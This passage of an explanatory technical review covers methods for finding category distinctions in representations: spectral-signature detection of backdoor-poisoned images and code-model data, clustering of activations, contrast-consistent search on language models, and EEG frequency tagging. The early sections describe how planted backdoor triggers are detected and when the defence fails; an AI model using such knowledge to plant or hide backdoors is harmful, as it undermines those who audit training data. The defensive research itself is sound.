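where σ² is now an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. If 5% of the pictures are planted, the averages have to be about 11 standard deviations apart. They describe the constant 6 as somewhat arbitrary, and the condition guarantees success without being necessary for it.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs with 5,000 training pictures each. They trained a network on the contaminated data and recorded the activations of a late layer. Within each class, they scored every picture by its squared distance from the average along the top direction. They then removed the highest-scoring pictures, 1.5 times the assumed maximum number of planted ones, and trained a new network on the rest.

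In 14 of the 16 attacks in the main results, at most 10 of the 250 or 500 planted pictures remained. The backdoor worked on the new networks at most one percentage point more often than on a network trained on clean data. In one example, planting pictures among the cats raised the largest singular value, a measure of spread along the top direction, from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

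The method failed on the raw pixels, so the network had made the planted group easier to find. This makes sense because the mark reliably predicted the label. The result is good evidence of a learned distinction, but the test on raw pixels doesn't rule out that an untrained network would also have amplified the mark somewhat.

In another test, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and planted cars in it. The method removed every planted car in all eight of these attacks. The top direction evidently separated the cars from the pets well, even though the class also contained both cats and dogs. An experimenter looking for the difference between cats and dogs could have found the difference between cars and pets instead.

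Later work found that the method is sensitive to its settings. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested it on models that summarize computer code. They combined three types of attack with three shares of planted examples (1%, 5% and 10%) and tried 28 settings on each of the nine combinations. By their count, the usual setting was not the best in six of the nine. In one case, the attack still worked 100% of the time after cleaning with the usual setting, but only 4.29% of the time after cleaning with the best one.

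The number of principal directions used for scoring mattered most when only 1% of the examples were planted. Attacks still succeeded 97.8% of the time on average with one to three directions, compared with 10.8% with ten or more. This fits the formula, since a group of 1% adds only about a fifth as much variance as an equally distant group of 5%, so its direction can rank far down when directions are ordered by variance. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better, but the differences were small compared with the uncertainty. No setting worked well everywhere, and a defender wouldn't normally know the planted share. The original approach is still in use. For example, *SCRUB-FL* (2026) flags suspicious examples by their position along the top direction.

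### Recovering classes that the output cannot express

Clustering methods sort the activation vectors into groups. A common one, k-means, starts with k points as centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It always returns k groups, even when the vectors form a single round cloud, so the groups by themselves are not evidence of a category distinction.

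In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) used clustering to look for classes that a network's outputs could not distinguish. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as planes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 image network on the five merged labels. The training did not reward the network for telling a plane from a dog. Even if the network always chose the right pair, someone guessing the original class from its answers would be correct only half the time.

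By the end of training, the activations in the last layer had contracted into five tight clusters, as earlier research on neural collapse would predict, but each cluster contained two smaller ones. Yang and colleagues used t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a plane, and then k-means to find two groups in each merged class. They used these groups as labels to train a linear probe on the original activations. The probe identified the ten original classes in new pictures with more than 93% accuracy, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

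This procedure used some outside information, because the researchers specified that every merged class contained two groups. To match the groups to the original classes, they also tried every possible matching and reported the best result. If a pair of groups were meaningless, choosing the better of its two matchings would give only slightly more than 50% accuracy within the pair, so that choice doesn't explain the 93%.

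The experiment is strong evidence that a layer can separate categories that the output merges. But planes and dogs look very different, and Yang and colleagues attribute the smaller clusters to the structure of the pictures. An untrained network might therefore show those clusters too.

A companion experiment shows that labels can create clusters too. Yang and colleagues split each original class into two at random, so nothing in the pictures systematically distinguished the two halves. The activations first moved towards ten clusters, one for each original class, and later split into 20. A cluster in a network's activations on its training data may therefore reflect arbitrary labels the network has memorised.

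The smaller clusters appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG. They also depended on the classes. When the researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100's 20 official groups of related classes, bicycles overlapped with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, but buses and trains stayed separate from the bicycles and motorcycles. Clustering is therefore more likely to recover a broad distinction, such as between animals and tools, than one between similar kinds of tool.

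### Fitting a readout to contradictory answers

Contrast-consistent search fits a readout without labels by using a rule that the categories must obey. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to find out whether a language model represents a statement as true or false. They reasoned that, even without labels, a readout of truth that gives a statement a probability of 0.9 should give its negation a probability of 0.1.

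For the running example, the experimenter would give the model each question twice with opposite answers, such as "Is a chisel a tool? Yes" and "Is a chisel a tool? No". The experimenter stores the activation vectors and subtracts the average of all "Yes" vectors from each "Yes" vector, and likewise for "No". Otherwise the readout could simply learn to recognise the last word. The readout has the same form as a linear probe and gives the two versions of a question the scores p⁺ and p⁻. Training looks for weights that minimise the average of

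(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two scores add up to one. The second penalises scores that don't clearly favour one answer. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and scores of 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. The final score for each question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

Burns and colleagues found that the method often worked well with few pairs, and that simpler clustering methods came close to its accuracy. They took the method's success with so few pairs as a sign that truth is a prominent feature of the activations.

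Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, object that the method finds whatever is most prominent, whether or not it is truth. Let g be any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the name has more than five letters. A readout with p⁺ = g and p⁻ = 1 − g gives one version a score of 1 and the other 0, so its loss is zero. The loss therefore can't distinguish a readout of whether the answer is correct from a readout of whether the name is long. The proof doesn't show that a linear readout can express every such property or that training will find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

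Researchers gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, film reviews followed by the answer "positive" or "negative". With the normal prompts, the methods that used no labels usually recovered whether the review was positive. The researchers then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA, k-means and many of the contrast-consistent readouts sorted the prompts by the added word instead. Those readouts differed from one another only in their random starting weights.

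When the prompt included a more natural distraction, the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods likewise predicted her opinion instead of the review's. In a third experiment, the prompt only described Alice's general views, and almost half of the contrast-consistent readouts learned her implied opinion on the texts to which it applied. This is a serious problem for finding out what a model itself treats as true, because the model may also represent what other people believe.

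Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, traced this pull towards prominent features to the second term of the loss. That term rewards large scores, positive or negative, which are easier to obtain along directions in which the activations vary a lot, so it favours the top principal directions. On five sets of statements, readouts trained with only this term were 81% to 100% accurate, while those trained with only the first term, the consistency rule that motivated the method, were 60% to 70% accurate.

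They also found that accuracy could depend heavily on the random starting weights. On one set of questions, it averaged 71% over 30 starts, with a standard deviation of 14 points. Their alternative avoids random starts by turning the search into an eigenvalue problem. Suppose the two versions of a question have the values a and −a along some direction. Their squared difference is (2a)² = 4a², which exceeds the sum of their squares, 2a². If both have the value a, the difference is zero. The method looks for directions in which the squared differences exceed the sums of squares by the most. Along these directions, the two versions tend to lie on opposite sides of zero.

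This method gives the same answer every time, and the eigenvalues show how many contrasts the data contain. A single large eigenvalue suggests one clear contrast. Sets of statements on which the original method was unreliable tended to have several eigenvalues of similar size.

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2026), Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal tested how well contrast-consistent readouts work when the wording changes. They paired harmful claims, mostly about groups of people, with safe ones and made a "Yes" and a "No" version of each claim, giving four inputs per pair. Some pairs differed by the word "not", while others expressed the opposite view in different words. In a control set, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". They applied the method to every layer of 16 language models with 110 million to 9 billion weights.

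One of their measures was the contradiction index:

p(safe, yes) × p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) × p(harmful, no)

The measure is high if the readout accepts both of two opposing claims or rejects both. In the larger models, it differed by only 0.073 on average between the two main sets of pairs, but by 0.322 between the sets with and without a meaningful "not". Sadiekh and colleagues conclude that the readouts reflect knowledge encoded in the models rather than superficial cues.

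The control shows that the meaning of "not" matters. The word's presence alone would also have been a poor clue, since it was almost equally common in harmful and safe claims. But replacing "not" removes every difference in meaning between the two claims, including whether they are friendly or hostile, so the readout could have tracked hostility and still passed this test.

The readouts also worked in only some layers. Accuracy reached 75% in 28% of the layers in models with at least 2 billion weights, but in only 1.6% of the layers in smaller models. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The researchers used this accuracy to select the layers for their main comparison, which they couldn't have done without labels.

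### Which category is it?

Clustering separates items into groups without naming the groups. If k-means splits 1,200 names into two groups, the result is the same whether the experimenter calls them "animals" and "tools" or the other way round. The sign of a principal direction is also arbitrary, because the data have the same variance along u and −u. In contrast-consistent search, with the symmetric version of the loss that Farquhar and colleagues used, replacing every score p with 1 − p leaves the loss unchanged. To decide which side means "true", the original method compares the readout's answers with labelled answers and reverses the readout if fewer than half of its answers are correct.

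A few labelled names are enough to test whether the two groups match the categories. If ten names, five from each category, all fall on the matching sides, chance is an unlikely explanation, because random groups of equal size would produce this result in about 2 of 1,024 cases, counting both ways of matching the groups to the categories.

It is harder to find out whether the groups are animals and tools, rather than living and man-made things or long and short names. Schouten and Bloem encountered this problem with a set of questions about causes and effects, where two eigenvalues stood out. They expected the top direction to separate correct from incorrect answers, but its accuracy was close to chance. When they read the examples with the most extreme values, they found that it separated unpleasant from pleasant events. The second direction identified the correct answers with 70% accuracy.

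Reading extreme examples can suggest what a distinction is, but several descriptions may fit the same examples. The experimenter can compare these descriptions by testing names that fit one but not another. A sofa is man-made but not a tool, so if "sofa", "curtain" and "necklace" all fall on the same side as "chisel", the distinction is probably broader than tools. As with probes, names whose length would suggest the wrong group can show whether the groups depend on length. The experimenter must know the categories of these names to choose them, so interpreting the groups requires labels even though finding them did not.

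## How does frequency tagging reveal categories in the brain?

In frequency tagging, researchers insert items of one category at regular intervals into a fast stream of other items, then look for a brain response that recurs at the same rate. This response means that the brain reacts differently, on average, to the inserted items. The reason may be their category, but experiments have also produced the response with items that differed only in how often they appeared. Like a probe or a mean difference, the method requires category labels from the start, which researchers use here to order the items.

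### A face in every fifth position

Rossion, Torfs and colleagues (2015), in *Fast periodic presentation of natural images reveals a robust face-selective electrophysiological response*, showed 12 people 5.88 photographs per second for 60 seconds at a time. Every fifth photograph was a face (the deviant item), and the other four were randomly chosen animals, plants, buildings and other objects (the base items). The faces therefore appeared 5.88/5 = 1.18 times per second, which makes the deviant frequency 1.18 hertz (Hz). The experimenters recorded the brain's electrical activity with 128 electrodes on the scalp, using electroencephalography (EEG).

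If the brain responded to faces and objects in the same way, the EEG would repeat with every photograph, at 5.88 Hz. Every fifth photograph is a face, so a response that only faces produce repeats at 1.18 Hz, the deviant frequency. The response at this frequency therefore reflects a difference between the categories, and the researchers don't have to subtract a separate recording for objects.

The experiment used 200 pictures of objects and 50 faces that varied in size, viewpoint, lighting and background. If it had used the same face every time, the brain could have distinguished that face from the objects by a detail such as a bright patch in one corner. To produce a strong response at 1.18 Hz, the brain has to distinguish faces from objects and respond similarly to very different faces.

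A significant response at 1.18 Hz shows that faces differ from objects on average, but not that every face does. Suppose a random half of the faces produced a distinct response and the other half produced the same response as objects. The average difference between faces and objects would halve, so the response at 1.18 Hz would also halve rather than disappear. Rossion and colleagues' claim that generalisation across faces is mandatory, because responding to only some of them would break the rhythm, is therefore too strong.

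### Finding a weak rhythm in a noisy recording

The brain is always active, so the response to the faces is only a small part of the EEG. To find it, researchers use the Fourier transform, which calculates how strongly a recording oscillates at each frequency. For N measurements, with xₜ the voltage at time t, the amplitude A at frequency f is

a = (2/N) Σ xₜ cos(2πft)

b = (2/N) Σ xₜ sin(2πft)

A = √(a² + b²)

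The formula compares the recording with two reference waves of frequency f, a cosine and a sine. If the recording contains a wave of the same frequency, it stays in step with the reference waves and their products add up. A wave of another frequency drifts in and out of step, so the products cancel out. The formula needs both reference waves because the brain's response may lag behind the pictures by any amount.

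A recording of T seconds can separate frequencies that are 1/T Hz apart, so 60 seconds gives steps of about 0.017 Hz. The rhythmic response falls into a single step, while the background activity is spread over all of them. Suppose a wave with an amplitude of 1 microvolt (µV) lies in random noise with a standard deviation of 10 µV. The wave would be invisible in the raw recording. But with 250 measurements per second for 60 seconds, the noise has an average amplitude of only about 0.14 µV at each frequency, roughly a seventh of the wave's amplitude. A recording four times as long would halve the noise at each frequency without reducing the wave.

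Real EEG noise is stronger at some frequencies than at others, so researchers compare each amplitude with those nearby. Rossion and colleagues used the 20 surrounding frequencies, ten on each side, leaving out the immediate neighbours. The signal-to-noise ratio is the amplitude divided by the average of these 20. The z-score also takes into account how much they vary:

z = (amplitude − average of neighbours) / standard deviation of neighbours

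For example, if the amplitude is 0.30 µV and its neighbours average 0.10 µV with a standard deviation of 0.05 µV, the signal-to-noise ratio is 3 and z is 4. Many studies count a response as significant if z is above about 3.1, a threshold that normally distributed noise would exceed 0.1% of the time. However, noise amplitudes in a single recording aren't normally distributed, and would exceed this threshold about 0.5% of the time. The discrepancy shrinks when researchers average the amplitudes over many people or electrodes.

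In the face experiment, the response to a face peaked about 160 milliseconds after the face appeared, fell to a trough at 220 and peaked again at about 410. The Fourier transform represents any repeating pattern as a sum of smooth waves at the repetition rate and its whole multiples, called harmonics. Because the response to a face isn't a single smooth wave, it also appears at 2.35 Hz, 3.53 Hz and so on. Every fifth multiple coincides with the base frequency of 5.88 Hz or one of its multiples. Researchers leave these out because every photograph contributes to them, whether or not it shows a face.

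### Results and controls in the face experiment

Averaged over all participants and electrodes, the z-score was 16.4 at 1.18 Hz and 41.0 at 2.35 Hz, and the response remained significant up to 16.46 Hz. Each of the 12 participants had a significant response after a single 60-second sequence. The response was generally strongest over the right side of the back of the head.

In one control condition, Rossion and colleagues showed the same photographs in random order. The response at 5.88 Hz was as strong as before, but there was no significant response at 1.18 Hz or its harmonics. In another condition, they kept a face in every fifth position but scrambled all the pictures, preserving the overall amounts of coarse and fine detail while destroying every recognisable shape. Again, there was no significant response at 1.18 Hz.

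They conclude that simple visual features don't contribute to the face response. The scrambled pictures rule out an explanation based only on the amounts of coarse and fine detail. But scrambling also removes round outlines and other simple shapes that are more common among faces, so the response to the intact pictures could still depend partly on these shapes. Varying the pictures doesn't solve this problem, because a feature only has to differ between faces and objects on average to produce a response at 1.18 Hz.

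The participants didn't have to say anything about the pictures. They pressed a key when a small cross in the centre changed colour, which it did at random times, so the task couldn't produce a rhythm at 1.18 Hz. They also couldn't tell the regular sequences from the random ones. The method is therefore useful for studying people who can't answer questions, and *Frequency tagging with infants* describes its use with babies.

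### From faces to the meaning of words

Pictures of animals look different from pictures of tools, so a response to a change of category may be partly visual. Written words mostly avoid this problem because their appearance has little to do with their meaning. Volfart, Rice and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit, automatic semantic word categorisation in the left occipito-temporal cortex*, showed 14 French speakers four written words per second for 70 seconds. In one type of sequence, three animal names preceded each city name, so the cities appeared at 1 Hz. Other sequences had animals among cities, countries among vegetables or vegetables among countries. Each category contained 23 words, and the researchers matched the paired categories for word length, frequency of letter pairs and number of similarly spelled words.

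The researchers added up the amplitudes at 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 Hz, leaving out 4 Hz because it was the base frequency. The sum was significant at ten neighbouring electrodes, nearly all of them on the left side of the back of the head. In areas chosen before the analysis, the sum averaged 0.11 µV on the left and 0.03 µV on the right (p = 0.023). At the electrode with the strongest response, the signal-to-noise ratio was only about 1.35. The amplitude at 1 Hz was not significant there by itself, so the evidence came from the harmonics.

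The matching makes spelling an unlikely explanation, but every sequence combined common nouns for living things with proper names of places. The brain may have responded to the difference between common nouns and proper names instead of, or as well as, the difference between categories such as animals and cities. Sequences combining two categories of common nouns, such as animals and tools, could have separated these explanations.

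### Is the category responsible, or repetition?

The design also makes each deviant word appear less often than each base word. In each 70-second sequence, participants saw 210 base words and 70 deviant words. With 23 words in each category, each base word appeared about nine times and each deviant word about three times. The brain might respond differently to the deviant words simply because they are rarer.

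*Frequency-based neural discrimination in fast periodic visual stimulation* (De Rosa, Ktori and colleagues, 2022) tested whether rarity alone is enough for the brain to distinguish one group of words from another. For each participant, the researchers randomly split 16 Italian words into eight base words and eight deviants. A 60-second sequence showed six words per second, and every fifth word was a deviant. Each base word appeared 36 times and each deviant 9 times, and nothing else systematically distinguished the two groups.

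The 29 participants included in the analysis nevertheless had a significant response at the deviant frequency of 1.2 Hz and its harmonics. Made-up words, strings of consonants and strings of invented characters also produced significant responses, on both sides of the head, with p-values between 0.0003 and 0.0164. One possible reason is that repetition weakens the brain's response to the frequent base items. Another is that the brain learns to expect the frequent items and responds more strongly to the rare ones. Both explanations require that earlier items affect the brain's response to later ones.

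The responses in earlier studies might therefore have come from repetition rather than category. Volfart and colleagues had argued that an effect of repetition should grow during the experiment, whereas the response they measured was stable within each sequence and across repeated sequences. This is only moderate evidence against a repetition effect, because an effect that built up in the first few seconds would also look stable.

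Lochy, Rossion and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic and attentional factors*, tested whether the words' rarity contributes to the response by changing the number of different base items, the strings shown between the words. They showed 22 French speakers ten letter strings per second, and every fifth string was one of 30 real words. In the first version, there were 30 base items, and each appeared 16 times per sequence, while each word appeared four times. In the second, there were 120 base items, and each appeared four times, as often as each word. The response should have been larger in the first version if rarity contributed to it, but the average amplitudes were almost identical, at 0.313 µV and 0.311 µV.

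The response depended on language. It averaged 0.411 µV when the words appeared among mostly unpronounceable strings and 0.213 µV among made-up words that resembled real ones. It was also about three times as large on the left side of the head as on the right, while the response to rarity in the experiment by De Rosa and colleagues was similar on both sides. Lochy and colleagues suggest that the earlier effect arose because the brain can learn the frequencies of eight items more easily than those of 30. But they calculated that they would have needed 52 participants to detect a small effect reliably, so repetition may still have contributed slightly.

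A control experiment on word meaning varied both the number of words and the consistency of the categories. In a 2022 conference abstract, Volfart, Rice and colleagues, in *Implicit, automatic semantic word categorisation as revealed by fast periodic visual stimulation*, report results from 17 people who saw sequences of animal and city names. The base and deviant sets contained either 8 or 24 words each. In the consistent sequences, one set contained only animals and the other only cities. In the mixed sequences, both sets were half animals and half cities, so the deviant words were rarer but didn't belong to a different category. The responses at 1 Hz over the left side of the back of the head were as follows:

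| Words in each set | Consistent categories | Mixed categories |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Significant response | Significant response, with no overall difference in amplitude |
| 24 | Larger response | No significant response |

With eight words in each set, a researcher who tested only the consistent sequences could have mistaken a repetition effect for knowledge of animals and cities. With 24 words, rarity alone no longer produced a significant response. This supports the original result, which came from 23 words per category. The ratio of base to deviant repetitions is the same at any set size, as long as the sets are equal, so the repetition effect seems to depend on how often people see each word.

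*Categorical Discrimination, Not Statistical Learning, Drives Neural Responses* (Kostanian, 2026), a conference abstract, reports a result that doesn't fit this explanation. Seventeen people saw six characters per second. In the first condition, every fifth character was an invented letter among Cyrillic letters. In the second, all the characters were invented, and those in every fifth position were rarer. In the third, 12 invented characters appeared equally often and in random order, so nothing distinguished every fifth position. All three conditions produced significant responses at 1.2 Hz and its harmonics. The response was larger in the first condition than in the other two, which didn't differ significantly.

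Kostanian concludes that the response reflects both categories and a general physiological mechanism that produces rhythms at fractions of the base frequency, and finds no evidence that rarity has an effect. De Rosa and colleagues had no condition with equally frequent items, so such a mechanism could have contributed to their result. In a check for responses at other fractions of their 6 Hz base frequency, five of eight tests were significant at 3 Hz. But only two of 24 were significant at 1, 1.5 and 2 Hz, about as many as expected by chance, while all eight were significant at the deviant frequency. A general mechanism also wouldn't explain why the response in the mixed sequences disappeared when Volfart and colleagues used more words. So the evidence that repetition has an effect with small sets is still fairly good, although two of these studies are short abstracts with small samples.

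Kostanian's third condition also affects which controls are needed. If a response can occur at the deviant frequency even when nothing distinguishes the items there from the rest, comparing its amplitude with the amplitudes at neighbouring frequencies isn't enough to establish a category distinction. Researchers also need a control sequence with the same timing but no regular change of category.

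The order of the items can also create a rhythm. In *Tracking Visual Statistical Learning with Steady-State Visual Evoked Potentials*, Ganea, Garber and colleagues (2026) showed 51 adults images in fixed groups of three. The strength of the response at 1.11 Hz, the rate at which the groups appeared, depended on how the groups related to the categories of the images. Reaction times to the last image in a group showed a similar pattern, which suggests that people had learned the order. Choosing the items at random within each category, as in the face and word experiments, avoids such groups.

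### How reliable is the response in one person?

A test for babies or patients has to work for individuals as well as group averages. Lochy and colleagues report that all 22 participants had a significant response to words among unpronounceable strings in at least one condition. This criterion is lenient because each person had eight chances to pass (two sides of the head, two tasks and two versions of the sequence). If the chances were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, about a third of people would pass with no real response. More convincingly, 15 of the 22 had a significant response in every condition. For words among realistic made-up words, 10 did.

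Lochy and colleagues also cite an earlier study of English readers in which only 10% of the datasets contained a significant response to words. A missing response in one person is therefore weak evidence that they don't distinguish the categories. Attention also affects the size of the response, even though participants don't have to report anything about the words. The average response was 0.342 µV when people watched for colour changes in two bars on either side of the words, and 0.282 µV when they watched a cross in the middle.

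### Comparison with ordinary evoked responses

In a traditional EEG experiment, researchers show one picture at a time and average the voltage over many presentations. Faces typically produce a trough called the N170 between 130 and 200 milliseconds after they appear, followed by a peak called the P2. If the tagged response to faces measured the same process as the N170, people with a larger N170 should also have a larger tagged response.

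Yildirim-Keles, Stacchi and Caldara (2025), in *Cross-Validating the Electrophysiological Markers of Early Face Categorization*, tested this in 33 people using both methods. The size of the N170, measured when faces were shown one at a time, had no significant association with the tagged response, but the difference between the N170 and the P2 accounted for 26% of its variation between people. This makes sense mathematically, because a Fourier amplitude depends more on the swing from trough to peak than on the depth of the trough. Yildirim-Keles and colleagues conclude that the tagged response reflects a later and more complex combination of processes than the N170.

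However, their data don't rule out a contribution from the N170. The tagged response is a difference between faces and objects, so the closest comparison is the evoked response to faces minus the evoked response to objects. In that comparison, the N170 alone accounted for 25% of the variation and the swing from N170 to P2 for 29%. None of the brain measures predicted people's scores on a face memory test, so researchers shouldn't take a larger tagged response as a sign that someone recognises faces better.

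### Testing the harmonics together

Researchers usually sum or average the response over its harmonics before comparing two conditions. This makes a weak response easier to detect but discards information about its shape. A smooth response has most of its amplitude at the deviant frequency, while one with several sharp peaks has more at the harmonics, so two responses with the same total can differ considerably in shape.

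*Preserving Harmonic Structure in FPVS‐Oddball* (Hermann, Wong and Stothart, 2026) proposes a permutation test that keeps the harmonics separate. The test first compares the two conditions at every combination of electrode and harmonic. It then groups combinations with large differences if they involve neighbouring electrodes at the same harmonic, or the same electrode at any two harmonics. Finally, it sums the test statistics in each group and compares the total with the largest group total from each of 10,000 shuffles of the conditions.

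Hermann and colleagues tried the new test on recordings from 19 people who saw pictures of either real or invented objects among scrambled pictures. After they equalised the overall strength of the responses, the usual test on the average over harmonics showed no significant difference (p = 0.031, threshold 0.025). The new test showed two groups of electrodes and harmonics with stronger responses to real objects (p = 0.013 and p = 0.018). Both groups were at harmonics of the 0.5 Hz deviant frequency, between 1.5 and 2.5 Hz. Hermann and colleagues cautiously suggest that the difference reflects the additional processing of meaning.

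The p-values from the two tests are fairly close, so the new test's advantage over the usual one is less clear than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest. In a second dataset, on the angles of lines, both tests found significant differences, and the new one gave more detail about the harmonics involved. The new test can't establish that a difference exists at one particular electrode or harmonic, because its p-value applies to the whole group of electrodes and harmonics. The harmonics all describe the shape of the same repeating response, so each one doesn't correspond to a separate process in the brain. That shape changes with presentation speed, so Hermann and colleagues recommend comparing only conditions with the same base and deviant frequencies.

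## What does frequency tagging add in a feedforward network?

In a feedforward network, frequency tagging measures the same thing as subtracting average activations. The network's response to an item doesn't depend on the items before it, so the response at the deviant frequency is the mean difference between the two categories divided by a known number. Presenting the items in a regular order adds no information about the categories. The usual signal-to-noise ratio can also mislead, because a network with fixed weights has no background activity to compare the response with.

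### From a sequence to a mean difference

Suppose an experimenter shows the network N names one at a time, with tools as base items and an animal in every p-th place. The experimenter chooses the names at random within each category and records one unit's activation xₜ at each place t. We count the places from 0, so the animals are at t = 0, p, 2p and so on, and N is a multiple of p. As before, μ_A and μ_T are the unit's averages over all possible animal and tool names, and δ = μ_A − μ_T. If gₜ is 1 for an animal and 0 for a tool, the expected activation at place t is

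E xₜ = μ_T + δgₜ

For a network with memory, this formula would need further terms for the earlier items.

The Fourier coefficient at a frequency of k/p cycles per item is

F_k = (1/N) Σ xₜ e^(−2πikt/p)

This combines the cosine and sine sums used for the EEG into one complex number, and its length |F_k| is half the amplitude A defined there. We can picture each activation as an arrow that points k/p of a full turn further round than the one before. Over p items, arrows of equal length cancel out, so μ_T disappears from the sum. From one animal to the next, the arrow makes k complete turns and points in the same direction again, so the N/p contributions of δ add up:

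E F_k = (1/N) × (N/p) × δ = δ/p, for k = 1, …, p − 1

For example, if p is 5 and the unit averages 0.6 for tools and 1.1 for animals, the expected coefficient is (1.1 − 0.6)/5 = 0.1 at the deviant frequency and at each of its harmonics below the presentation rate. At six names per second, these frequencies are 1.2, 2.4, 3.6 and 4.8 Hz. The last two mirror the first two and add no information, because there is only one measurement per name. At 6 Hz nothing cancels, so the coefficient is the unit's average over all the names, 0.7.

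In a brain recording, the sizes of the harmonics depend on the shape of the response in time, which is why Hermann and colleagues test them separately. The network's response to a name is a single number with no shape in time, so the expected coefficient is the same at every harmonic. Presentation rate also matters in the brain. *Visual Stimulation Under 4 Hz, Not at 10 Hz, Generates the Highest-Amplitude* (Retter and Schiltz, 2025) reports that people's tagged responses are largest at rates below 4 Hz. The rate has no effect on a feedforward network, which does the same sequence of calculations at six names per second as at 600.

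### Why the order adds nothing

The result also holds for the particular names in the experiment. If m_A and m_T are the averages of the recorded activations, then

(F₁ + F₂ + … + F_{p−1}) / (p − 1) = (m_A − m_T)/p

exactly. The experimenter could therefore run each name through the network separately, store the activations and put them into a periodic order afterwards. Placing an animal in every seventh position instead of every fifth would move the peak from 1/5 to 1/7 of a cycle per item, without running the network again. Shuffling the stored activations would make the peak disappear, apart from chance. This is the equivalent of showing people the pictures in random order, and with a network it amounts to the permutation test described earlier.

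Brain researchers sometimes present the built-in contrast as an advantage of the method. *Rapid categorization of natural face images in the infant right hemisphere* describes the comparison between faces and objects as part of the sequence, with no need to subtract conditions recorded at different times. This helps with babies because their attention and background activity can change between recordings. A feedforward network's activations don't drift, and the experimenter knows which activation belongs to which name. The Fourier transform does the subtraction, because the arrows for the base items cancel the part of the response that both categories share.

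For a whole layer, the expected coefficients form the vector δ/p, so frequency tagging shares subtraction's blind spots, sensitivity to surface features and upward bias in squared distances.

One exception is batch normalisation, a step in many image networks that rescales activations. During training, it uses averages across the images processed together, so one image can affect the activations for another. Switching the network to its testing mode prevents this by fixing the averages.

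### Regression on the deviant positions

A regression gives the same mean difference. The experimenter fits

xₜ = c + b·gₜ + error

by choosing the c and b that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The model can predict only two values, c for tools and c + b for animals. The single value closest to a set of numbers, in terms of squared error, is their average, so c = m_T and b = m_A − m_T. The usual test of whether b is zero is the ordinary two-sample t-test with equal variances.

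We can also write the deviant indicator as a sum of waves of equal size:

gₜ = (1/p) Σ e^(2πikt/p), for k = 0, …, p − 1

Regression on the indicator therefore combines all the harmonics, each with the correct phase, whereas a conventional frequency analysis measures their amplitudes. Regression also works when the animals appear at irregular intervals, and the experimenter can include surface features in the same fit.

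### How much evidence the amplitude loses

Suppose a list of 500 names has an animal in every fifth place, with a true difference of 0.5 between the categories and a standard deviation of 1 within each. The expected coefficient at one harmonic is 0.1, so its squared length is 0.01. Random variation among the names adds noise with an average power of σ²/N = 1/500 = 0.002 at every frequency. The signal power at that harmonic is therefore 5 times the average noise power.

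For subtraction, there are 100 animals and 400 tools, so the variance of the mean difference is 1/100 + 1/400 = 0.0125. The squared t-statistic is about

0.5²/0.0125 = 20

This is four times the ratio at one harmonic, and in general the factor is p − 1.

Part of the loss comes from ignoring the phase. We know that the animals are at t = 0, 5, 10 and so on, so the expected coefficient is real, but half of the noise is in the imaginary part. Using only the real part lowers the noise power to 0.001 and raises the ratio to 10. The second harmonic adds another 10, for a total of 20, which matches the t-test.

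The table shows the p-value for each method if the results equal these expected values and the noise is normally distributed:

| Method | Squared response divided by noise power | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One harmonic, amplitude only | 5 | 0.007 |
| Both harmonics, amplitudes only | 5 + 5 = 10 | 0.0005 |
| One harmonic, known phase | 10 | 0.002 |
| Both harmonics, known phase (same as subtraction) | 10 + 10 = 20 | 0.00001 |

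Ignoring the phase reduces statistical power in brain research too. In simulations reported in *Statistical analysis of periodic data in neuroscience* (Baker, 2021), a t-test on amplitudes detected weak signals much less often than a joint test of the real and imaginary parts. Amplitudes can't be negative, so for weak signals their distribution is also skewed, which violates an assumption of the t-test. Running a separate t-test on each part raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 10%. Baker recommends the joint test, which works without knowing the phase in advance as long as the phase is fairly consistent across recordings. In a feedforward network the phase is known exactly, so the joint test has less power than a test that uses that phase.

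The periodic design also uses names inefficiently. If the experimenter used 250 animals and 250 tools in any order, the variance of the mean difference would fall to 0.008 and the squared t-statistic would rise to about 31. Brain researchers need the deviants to be less frequent than the base items so that the two rates differ, but subtracting one category's mean from the other's works with equal numbers of each.

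### Noise in a network that repeats itself

A feedforward network with fixed weights gives the same activations for a name every time, apart from tiny rounding errors, so the only "noise" in its frequency spectrum is the variation among the items.

If each name appears once and the order within each category is random, the neighbouring frequencies give a fair estimate of what chance would produce. In the example with 500 names, the amplitude at the deviant frequency would be about 2.6 times the average of its neighbours. The estimate fails when names repeat. Suppose the experimenter shows five tool names (chisel, pliers, rake, hammer, saw) 100 times in the same order. The activations repeat every five items, so the spectrum is zero except at multiples of 1/5 of a cycle per item. Unless the activations happen to cancel, the ratio at 1/5 is a positive number divided by zero, even though the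 sequence contains no animals.

Changing the order on each pass doesn't solve the problem. Imagine 20 animal and 80 tool names for which the true difference is zero and the standard deviation is 1. By chance, the averages of these particular names will typically differ by about √(1/20 + 1/80) = 0.25, which gives a coefficient of 0.05 at the deviant frequency. The noise falls as the sequence gets longer, but this coefficient doesn't:

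| Times each name appears | Length of sequence | Typical noise amplitude | Response divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 5 |
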